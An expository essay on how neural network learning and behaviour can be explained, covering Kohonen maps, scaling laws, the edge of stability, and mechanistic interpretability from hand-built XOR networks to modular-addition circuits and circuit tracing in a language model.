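Kohonen's map has a rule about as short as Oja's, but it has been much harder to explain. In *Self-organizing maps*, Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992) studied its simplest form, a row of units that each have one weight between 0 and 1. The inputs are random numbers in the same range. The unit whose weight is closest to the input wins, and the other units' weights move less the farther those units are from the winner. They proved that the weights will, with probability one, end up in rising or falling order and then stay that way.

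Their proof shows that from any starting weights, some finite sequence of inputs would sort the row. Because the inputs are random, such a sequence eventually occurs. Erwin and colleagues admit that this gives little insight into how the map forms. A similar argument would show that a pack of cards ends up in order if we keep shuffling it and stop once it is sorted. So we can soundly derive the result from the learning rule and still lack an explanation of it.

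A better explanation might be that Kohonen's map moves downhill as it learns, as back-propagation does. Each step of back-propagation lowers the error, so we can picture the weights as a ball rolling down a landscape whose height is the error. Researchers hoped to find a quantity, called an energy function, that Kohonen's map lowers in the same way.

Three units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and inputs are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1. The winner moves a full step towards the input, its neighbours move half a step, and a unit two places away doesn't move. If the average pulls on the weights came from a single landscape, nudging the second weight would change the pull on the first exactly as much as nudging the first would change the pull on the second. But the first effect is four times the second (0.15 against 0.0375, in units of the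 step size). The effects differ because nudging the second weight shifts both borders of the range of inputs that its unit wins, and both shifts affect the first unit, whereas nudging the first weight shifts only one border.

Erwin and colleagues proved that, in general, no single energy function exists, even if the pulls are rescaled by a factor that depends on the weights. They could find only a separate energy for each unit. Since the units affect one another's energies, the weights generally can't move in the direction that would lower the total fastest.

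There are ways around this result, but they have drawbacks. The result assumes a continuous range of inputs, so one way is to consider only a finite set of data, for which an energy function does exist. But *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure* (2008) shows that the map's resting points need not be minima of that function, and concludes that the function doesn't satisfactorily explain the map's behaviour. Another way is to change the rule so that the choice of winner also takes the neighbours' distances into account. According to *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020), the map then has an energy function, and Kohonen's original rule closely approximates the new one.

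For maps with more dimensions, even the proof of ordering is missing. When Cottrell, Fort and Pagès wrote *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007), they knew of a complete analysis only for a row of units with one-dimensional inputs. So decades of attempts can fail to derive what a learning rule does, even when the rule fits on one line. Modern networks are easier to analyze in one respect, because they train by reducing an error and so have a landscape by construction, but nobody knows its shape in much detail.

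### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe how things move under forces. They expect it to describe averages over many weights, just as the theory of gases describes averages over many molecules, and to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They offer five lines of evidence.

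One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Removing the nonlinear function from every unit gives a deep linear network, whose learning is still complicated because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitable data and starting weights, such a network learns stronger correlations between inputs and outputs before weaker ones. This resembles Oja's result. But a linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, so it cannot learn XOR.

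Theorists also study networks with infinitely many units per layer, where they can describe the units collectively instead of one by one. They have found that such networks can learn in two ways. In "lazy" learning, each weight barely moves, but the changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" learning, the hidden units change what they respond to. Finite networks can learn in both ways. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights lined up with those of the three units it was imitating. When they multiplied the output by 30, the hidden weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations of infinite ones, but Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet stated this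 belief precisely, let alone proved it.

A third line of work concerns the settings engineers choose before training. For example, if they double both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Theorists have worked out how to adjust the settings as networks get wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse its learning rate on a large one.

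Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between networks that differ in design. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The internal activity of different networks is often similar too, although how similar depends heavily on the measure used. If many different systems behave in the same way, something they share probably explains it.

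The remaining line of evidence consists of simple empirical laws, and two of these are worth working through.

### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model measures how poorly it predicts text, averaged over many tokens. As engineers increase a network's size, its training data or the computation they spend on it, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve called a power law. For size, we can write it as

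L(N) = E + A·N^−α

where N is the number of weights, E is a floor that no increase in size gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Some versions leave out E. Suppose that α is 0.1. A network ten times larger then has about 21% less loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes a network 1,024 times larger.

Scaling laws hold over a much wider range than Chauvin's formula for XOR networks, which would give a negative training time beyond about 360 hidden units. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that these laws hold across many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast a large training run's final loss before paying for it. He adds that researchers are still revising the laws' exact form.

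But the developers get α by training smaller networks and fitting a curve, and nobody can yet calculate it reliably in advance. Mathematicians have solved a case that shows what such a calculation would look like. If each unit in a Kohonen map updates alone, without its neighbours, training reduces the average squared distance between an input and the nearest unit's weights. Cottrell and colleagues report a theorem that, with n units placed as well as possible in a d-dimensional space, this average shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d). In one dimension, doubling the number of units cuts it to a quarter, but in 20 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many units. The exponent depends on the dimension of the data, so we can derive it without training anything.

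One proposed explanation of the scaling laws of large networks is similar. It traces α to the number of independent ways the data vary. Others are based on networks packing many features into few units, or on some skills being needed far more often than others in the data. Simon and colleagues add that α may also depend on the architecture and the version of gradient descent. They know of no theory that predicts α robustly in realistic settings, though they mention some recent progress.

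We can use a scaling law as a premise in a deductive explanation of why a certain network reached a certain loss. This explains about as much as deriving a planet's position from Kepler's laws. Alexander Atanasov, a physicist at Harvard and one of Simon's co-authors, makes this comparison in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* (May 2026). He and Cengiz Pehlevan had just published a simplified model of learning that they could analyse with statistical physics. The hope is that such models will explain why scaling laws hold, as Newton's theory did for Kepler's laws.

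### The edge of stability

The other law concerns the path that training takes, and here theorists can derive the number that experiments find. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight w as L = ½sw². The constant s is the curvature, so a larger s means a narrower valley. The slope at w is sw, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore takes w to w − ηsw, which is (1 − ηs)w. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. The weight approaches the bottom of the valley only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20:

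| Curvature s | Factor 1 − ηs | w over four steps, from w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 |
| 20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, 5.0625 |

In a network with many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small photographs, using all the images at every step and trying several learning rates. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η, the threshold past which we might expect training to fail, and then stayed at or just above it. They called this regime the edge of stability.

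The quadratic valley can't explain why training survives, because its curvature never changes. Let the curvature be a second weight v instead, so that L = ½vw². The slope in the direction of v is ½w², so each step lowers v, and lowers it more when w is swinging widely. If w starts at 1 and v at 25, with η = 0.1, the swings grow at first, as in the last row of the table. But they also push v down, slowly and then faster, and on the seventh step it drops from 20.5 to 16.7. After that the swings die away. Simon and colleagues describe a general account of this kind by Damian and colleagues, in which the oscillations move the weights towards flatter regions. In a real network, something keeps making the landscape sharper again, so the sharpness hovers near the threshold.

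This is a better explanation than the scaling laws provide, because we can see why the plateau is at 2/η and what would move it. Halving the learning rate, for example, doubles the sharpness at the plateau. The explanation is still incomplete, because mathematicians have proved that the sharpness rises in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic ones. The theory also works best when every step uses the whole dataset, but large networks usually train on a small batch of examples at a time.

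### Understanding the recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argued that we should look for understanding in how a network is trained. They propose that we understand a network through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training reduces or increases) and its learning rule, all of which fit into a few equations. The final weights hold what the network has learned from the data, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can condense that into something a person could grasp.

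Lillicrap and Kording support this with a comparison between games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go at that level. However many rules a Go player has, the remaining rules still contain a lot of useful information. Photographs seem to be like Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed networks either. They attribute this to the many facts about the world that no general principle entails, which a network has to store in order to use. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them.

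Unlike a list of weights, the recipe lets researchers change an ingredient and predict something about the result. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies this idea to the brain. Researchers can vary a network's architecture to study the role of inborn structure, its data to study the role of experience, or its objective to study why neurons in some region respond as they do.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out, however, that the dataset is an essential part of the recipe and is far from compact. Engineers can use the same architecture and learning rule to train one network to sort mammograms and another to sort photographs of dogs, so the recipe without the data can't explain why the first network detects dense breast tissue. Even with the data, the recipe may not determine how the network works, as the different solutions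 to XOR show.

Lillicrap and Kording also give a reason to doubt the analogy with physics that learning mechanics relies on. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each cell in a brain may be unique, with a history that goes back to birth. The work on infinitely wide networks partly answers this objection. In a wide layer, the units start out as random draws from the same distribution, and theorists can follow how training changes that distribution. This helps only if the final distribution is simple. If it has to contain everything the network has learned about balloons, it may be as hard to describe as the weights.

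### Doubts about the programme

Some critics object that people have searched for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences took decades to develop. Other critics say that the networks in the theory are far too primitive to teach us about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories already help engineers choose settings for large networks. This is a fair defense of the partial theories' usefulness, but it doesn't show that they will ever combine into a full theory.

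Another objection is that AI systems will work all this out before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved for some time, and they think people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. *Quick paper review*, an independent assessment of their paper, finds this reply the weakest, mainly because the reviewer considers present work less useful than they do. In any case, the objection concerns who will find the laws and doesn't affect whether any exist.

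Nguyen's outside view is more skeptical. He accepts scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks as predictive successes, but argues that most predictions about networks hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them, unlike the law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. He also notes that existing theory often can't predict when a network will work on new kinds of data. A science of learning ought to cover such cases, and average loss on familiar data is a poor guide to them.

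Theorists are still finding new cases they can solve. In July 2026, a team led by the physicist Jean Barbier in Trieste published an analysis of how one type of deep network learns and how much data it needs. Rudy Skerk, a team member, told the newspaper Primorski dnevnik (*Prišli do prelomnega odkritja o tem, kako se UI uči*) that the result came after almost 40 years of research in the field. The result is encouraging for those who think such problems can be solved, but it applies only to that type of network.

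### From average loss to a particular skill

A complete theory of scaling laws, including their exponents, would explain a regularity shared by many networks, but we might not be able to infer from it what any of them can do. Suppose one token in 10,000 in some text is the answer to an addition problem. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6 on those tokens, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of about 0.01. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005, so the average could follow the scaling curve almost perfectly whether or not the network ever learned addition.

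Laws of learning can explain a particular capacity when the data have a structure simple enough to write down. Oja's theorem explains why a unit comes to detect a pattern, because the outcome depends on the data only through their covariance matrix. Simon and colleagues cite solvable models of networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nobody knows what should take the place of the covariance matrix for ordinary language. Some critics conclude that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of learning, and Simon and colleagues reply that we need both.

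A comment on *Quick paper review* shows how far off this is. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how we could derive even that from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Until someone can, we will have no general way to predict from a description of the data which skills a language model will learn, or which will carry over from one task to another.

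These laws are even less able to explain a single output. Many networks with the same average loss give different answers to the same question, so the loss can't explain why one of them answered as it did. Simon and colleagues themselves expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to deal with questions of meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, and they compare biology to mechanistic interpretability, the search inside a finished network for the parts that produce its behaviour.

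## Can a trained network be explained as a mechanism?

Biologists usually explain a heartbeat by describing the heart's chambers, valves and pacemaker cells and showing how they work together, rather than by deriving it from laws. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain trained networks in the same way, but a network's only obvious parts are its units, and there may be millions of them, all doing the same kind of calculation.

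### Parts and what they do

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and drifting and binding are activities. Describing these stages explains the signal, provided that the description shows how each one leads to the next. If a scientist can write A → B → C but can't say how B leads to C, part of the explanation is missing.

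Unlike Hempel's account, the mechanistic account doesn't require a law. Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists can still work out what would happen if a single base in the DNA were different. They limited their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether the account applies to other sciences. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, extends it to deep networks. He adds that a mechanistic explanation can stop at components that people in a field find unproblematic. Someone explaining an XOR network can therefore take for granted that units add up weighted inputs, and doesn't have to describe transistors.

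In the hand-made XOR network, h1 turns the output on, and h2 cancels that effect when both inputs are on. But anyone can make up a story about what a unit does, so we need a way to check whether the story is true.

### Testing whether a unit belongs to the mechanism

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Neuroscientists can disable a sensory neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still reverses. They can also tap the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires.

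Critics objected that the second half of Craver's test is incoherent. To find out whether X affects Y, an experimenter has to change X without directly changing Y. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversing, and nobody can change a whole without changing at least one of its parts. Baumgartner and Casini call this objection decisive in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*.

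Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, agree that wholes don't act on their own parts. They reply that the experiments never required this, because someone who taps the worm's head changes only the event that sets off the behaviour. They replace the old test with three experiments, which we can run on h2:

| Experiment | Input | h2 | Output |
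|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the part | 1, 1 | held at 0 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 0 |
| Start the part | 1, 0 | forced to 1 instead of 0 | 0 instead of 1 |
| Trigger the behaviour and watch the part | changed from 1, 0 to 1, 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |

If we hold h2 at 0 for every input, the output becomes step(h1 − 0.5), and the network computes "or". So h2 turns "or" into "exclusive or" by making the output 0 when both inputs are active.

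Craver and colleagues also require that the activity an experimenter forces on a part be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that occurs naturally. Setting h2 to 5 would also turn the output off, but no input ever gives h2 that value, so the result would be poor evidence about how the network normally works.

A part can fail these experiments and still belong to the mechanism. Suppose we add a copy of h2, with the same weights, that also feeds the output with a weight of −1. If we silence either one for the input 1, 1, the output unit's total is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the output stays at 0 because the other unit is a backup. Craver and colleagues present their test only as a sufficient condition, so it allows for such cases. But researchers who only silence units, one at a time, will miss every part that has a backup.

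### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers often run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other, instead of setting it to 0. This is called activation patching. In the XOR network, the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1 and (1, 1) gives 0. If we copy h2 from the second run into the first, the output changes to 0. Copying h1 changes nothing, since it is 1 in both runs. So the difference between the two outputs passes entirely through h2. Patching keeps each unit within its normal range because the copied value comes from a real run.

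We can test a whole explanation with enough swaps. We write the explanation as a small program with its own intermediate values. Here, A is true if at least one input is on, B is true if both are, and the output is "A and not B". We pair A with h1 and B with h2. Every time we swap h1 between two runs of the network, we swap A between the same two runs of the program and compare the outputs. We do the same with h2 and B. If matched interventions always have matching effects, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of runs, so there are 16 swaps of h1 and 16 of h2, and the outputs match in all 32 cases.

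A rival program has the same A and B but outputs 1 when A and B differ. It gives the right answer for all four inputs, and its A and B always agree with h1 and h2, so we could not tell the two programs apart by watching the network run. But if we run the network on 0, 0 and copy in h2 from 1, 1, the output unit's total is 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the network outputs 0. The rival program would output 1, because A is false and B is true.

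A defender of the rival could object that no input ever turns h2 on while h1 is off, so the experiment puts the network in an artificial state. The matching requirement doesn't settle this, because each unit has a value it normally takes and only the combination is new. The swap still shows that the output unit is wired so that h2 can only turn it off. This matters to someone who wants to predict what happens when the network is damaged or altered, but not to someone who only cares about the four inputs.

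### What if no unit has a job of its own?

Some people doubt that large trained networks have parts the way a heart does. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe single units that respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. They attribute it to networks having to represent more features than they have units. Silencing units one at a time won't reveal a mechanism if each function is spread across many units that also serve other functions.

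The usual reply is that the parts are features, and that a feature can be a direction in the space of activations. A small change to the XOR network shows how this works. Suppose that its output unit receives two mixtures of h1 and h2 instead of the originals:

u = h1 + 2·h2

v = 2·h1 + h2

When one input is on, u is 1 and v is 2. When both are on, u and v are both 3. The combination (2u − v)/3 detects "both inputs", which neither unit does alone. It is 0 when one input is on and 1 when both are. Similarly, (2v − u)/3 is 1 when at least one input is on. The output is step(v − u − 0.5), which is still exclusive or. To switch off "both inputs" without disturbing "at least one input", we have to change both u, from 3 to 1, and v, from 3 to 2. The output then changes from 0 to 1, just as it did when we silenced h2.

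So a computation can be spread over many units and still have separable parts. But this reply would be weak if researchers could call any direction a part, since they could pick two directions in the space of u and v in infinitely many ways. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists have to posit before they can look for them. They adopt three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. We can test the last condition by patching. If we copy the pattern for "both inputs" into a run where only one input is on, the network should act as if both were on.

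To find a mechanism in a large network, researchers first record its activations on many inputs and look for directions that might be features. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Next, they follow the weights from one feature to another to find a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one task. Finally, they intervene on the circuit to test whether it works as they think. Every stage depends on theory. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

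Sometimes a single unit is a good part. Rabiza discusses a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues of units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They traced the weights backwards and found that early units detect small edges, later units join these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those. They then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a network's equivalent without training, although it covers only curves and not the whole task of recognising images.

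### A network that adds on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most complete mechanisms found in a trained network. The network was a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, and its task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It turns each number into a list of 128 values (an embedding), combines the two lists with components called attention heads, passes the result through 512 hidden units, and then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

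The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start nothing tells it that 9 comes between 8 and 10. What it learns is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. To do this with 113 numbers, the network goes through these steps:

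1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine them using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.
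4. The network does this for several values of k and adds up the results.

The last step matters because one circle isn't enough. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. Any other single k has the same problem with a different wrong answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.0.

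Nanda and colleagues give several pieces of evidence for this account. The embedding contains only six of the 56 possible frequencies in significant amounts, and later parts of the network use five of them. The output weights use the hidden units' activity along just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) account for 93% to 98% of the variance in that activity. The attention heads and most of the hidden units also fit simple formulas that each involve a single frequency.

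A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the researchers also intervened. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also replaced the network's final scores with the sum of five cosine waves that their account predicts. This sum explains 95% of the variance in the scores, and using it reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

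An improvement of this kind shows that the five waves produce the network's correct answers. It also shows that the description is not a perfect copy of the network, since a perfect copy would have the same loss. The description leaves out part of what the network does, which accounts for the missing 5% of the variance.

Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could also measure them separately throughout training. They found that the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers because weight decay, a standard part of the training procedure, keeps shrinking weights. The sudden jump in accuracy came during this last phase, after the mechanism was in place, so someone who watched only the accuracy would wrongly think that the network had suddenly learned to add.

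### One mechanism or several?

Zhong and colleagues found that a network with a different kind of attention can learn another mechanism, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The researchers called this algorithm the Pizza and the original the Clock. They also found networks that use both at once.

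McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us do a large modular sum by doing several small ones. To add 9 and 5 on a clock, we can work out that the answer has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also has a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up exactly like this. But each frequency in the network favours a set of answers that includes the right one, which is where all the sets overlap.

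This theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network uses grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the size of the clock). McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. The exceptions are networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding, which use every possible frequency.

They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their results differently. The comparison is helpful, but the shared algorithm leaves out how the neural network combines the two numbers, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. The shared algorithm better explains why so many networks need only a few frequencies, but to predict which pairs of numbers a particular network will do worst on, we need to know whether it averages points. Even when we can test a mechanism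 this thoroughly, we still have to decide how much detail to include. Other behaviours present a harder problem, because rival circuits can pass the same tests.

The choice of features can hide a mechanism. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier researchers found all the frequencies mixed together and concluded that these networks use a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mixing to how the researchers ordered the numbers. The paper first rewrites each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents, which in this example wrap around like the hours on a six-hour clock. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies stand out and the hidden units fall into clear groups.

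*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in an image generator that learns to add numbers shown as pictures. These results are encouraging for mechanists, but the researchers knew which mathematics to try because they knew exactly what the task was. Nobody has comparable mathematics for most of what a language model does.

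### Tracing circuits in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace mechanisms in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units were hard to interpret, so they trained a set of about 30 million features, each rarely active, to replace the model's hidden units. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph showing which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the output.

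One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer, Austin. A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features from another prompt, and the model answered Sacramento. This is the same kind of experiment as copying h2 between two runs of the XOR network, and it is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state.

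They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. The last-digit step is addition modulo 10, so this small part of the mechanism resembles what Nanda and colleagues had found in a network trained only on modular addition.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs covered only part of what the model was doing. The replacement features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it can't explain why each attention head attends to particular earlier words. By Machamer and colleagues' account,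 the graphs therefore leave out some of the activities that connect one stage of the mechanism to the next.

The quarter is the researchers' own judgement of how often they learned something, on prompts that they chose, so it doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The Dallas graph explains one output, and explaining how the model answers questions about capitals in general would take many more graphs, or a circuit that they share.

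Others have since developed these methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to find circuits with replacement features, and a different approach that trains networks with few connections to try to make their circuits simpler. It also proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, because there has been no standard way to do so.

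### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this research can succeed because networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour. When a network does well on new data, it must have picked up some structure from its training data, and it produces its outputs through the steps by which it uses this structure. The researcher's job is to extract these steps and put them in a form people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's, and behaviourally faithful if only its outputs do.

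The two XOR networks illustrate the difference. The trained network from 1985 has a hidden unit that comes on when neither input is on. An explanation based on detectors for "at least one" and "both" correctly predicts the trained network's rounded outputs, but it describes the steps of the hand-made network, so it is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the hand-made one.

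However, their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness only compares the intermediate values that the explanation predicts with the network's activations on a given set of inputs. The rival program for the XOR network, which checks whether A and B differ, passes this test perfectly even though it is wrong about how the output unit works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write elsewhere in the paper that the explanation's causal structure should also match the network's. This stronger requirement rules out the rival program, but researchers have to intervene on the network to check it.

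Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be *model-level*, so they concern the network itself and not the prompts, tools and other software around it. They must be *ontic*, referring to things that are really in the network and not to convenient fictions. They must be *causal-mechanistic*, going step by step from input to output without gaps. They must also be *falsifiable*, so an experiment could show that they are wrong.

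Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition meets these conditions reasonably well. A scaling law does not meet them, because it relates a network's size to its loss without describing any steps in between. The first condition also excludes much that people want explained. For example, if several AI agents work together and use tools, their interactions may cause a failure that even a perfect account of each agent's network might not explain.

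The claim that networks contain explanations is more controversial than the definition. A heart contains a mechanism for pumping blood, but few people would say that it contains an explanation of pumping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can say that networks contain explanations because, on the ontic view, an explanation consists of the real causes themselves. Someone who thinks explanations are things people give one another could accept all their evidence and say only that networks contain mechanisms. On either view, the network contains something that an explanation can be right or wrong about.

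It is uncertain how simple the mechanism in a trained network is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts. An accurate account of its steps could then be too long to help anyone, like the list of facts about balloons and clowns that Lillicrap and Kording expected to find in image recognisers.

### How much do researchers hope to explain?

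Researchers now disagree about whether to try to explain a whole network. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in current research. One, ambitious interpretability, aims at a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. Another, pragmatic interpretability, uses whatever partial understanding helps with a specific task, such as changing a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough to deal with the failures that matter most for safety.

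Ambitious researchers can point to modular addition, where the remaining gaps are small, and to multiplication, where people gave up on a simple mechanism too early. Pragmatic researchers can point out that a lot of work gave insight into how the language model handled only about a quarter of the prompts, and that newer models are larger. These cases don't settle the matter. Modular addition has one short algorithm that covers every input, and it would be surprising if general knowledge had one too.

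Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the ambitious programme depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. The weak form is that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. They give no argument that either form is true, and whether a network's features can always be put into human concepts is a separate problem. They also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can only be interpreted at a certain level of precision. On this view, calling an explanation "complete" has no meaning until somebody specifies how closely it has to match the network, and by what measure.

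How precise an explanation must be depends on what we want to do with it. An engineer who wants to make a model less likely to mention Texas may need to know only which features to turn down. Someone who wants a guarantee that a model will never do a certain thing needs a far more complete explanation, because any part of the network it leaves out could produce that behavior.

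## How can we tell whether a proposed mechanism is the right one?

The hand-made XOR network works by counting how many of its inputs are on. Here is another network, also written by hand, that does the same task in a different way:

h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)

y = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

This network compares its inputs. The unit h1 is on only when x1 is on and x2 is off, h2 is on only when x2 is on and x1 is off, and the output is on if either unit is on. The table shows how the comparing network handles each input, and what each network outputs when we hold h2 at 0.

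| x1, x2 | h1 (comparing) | h2 (comparing) | y in both networks | y with h2 silenced (comparing) | y with h2 silenced (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

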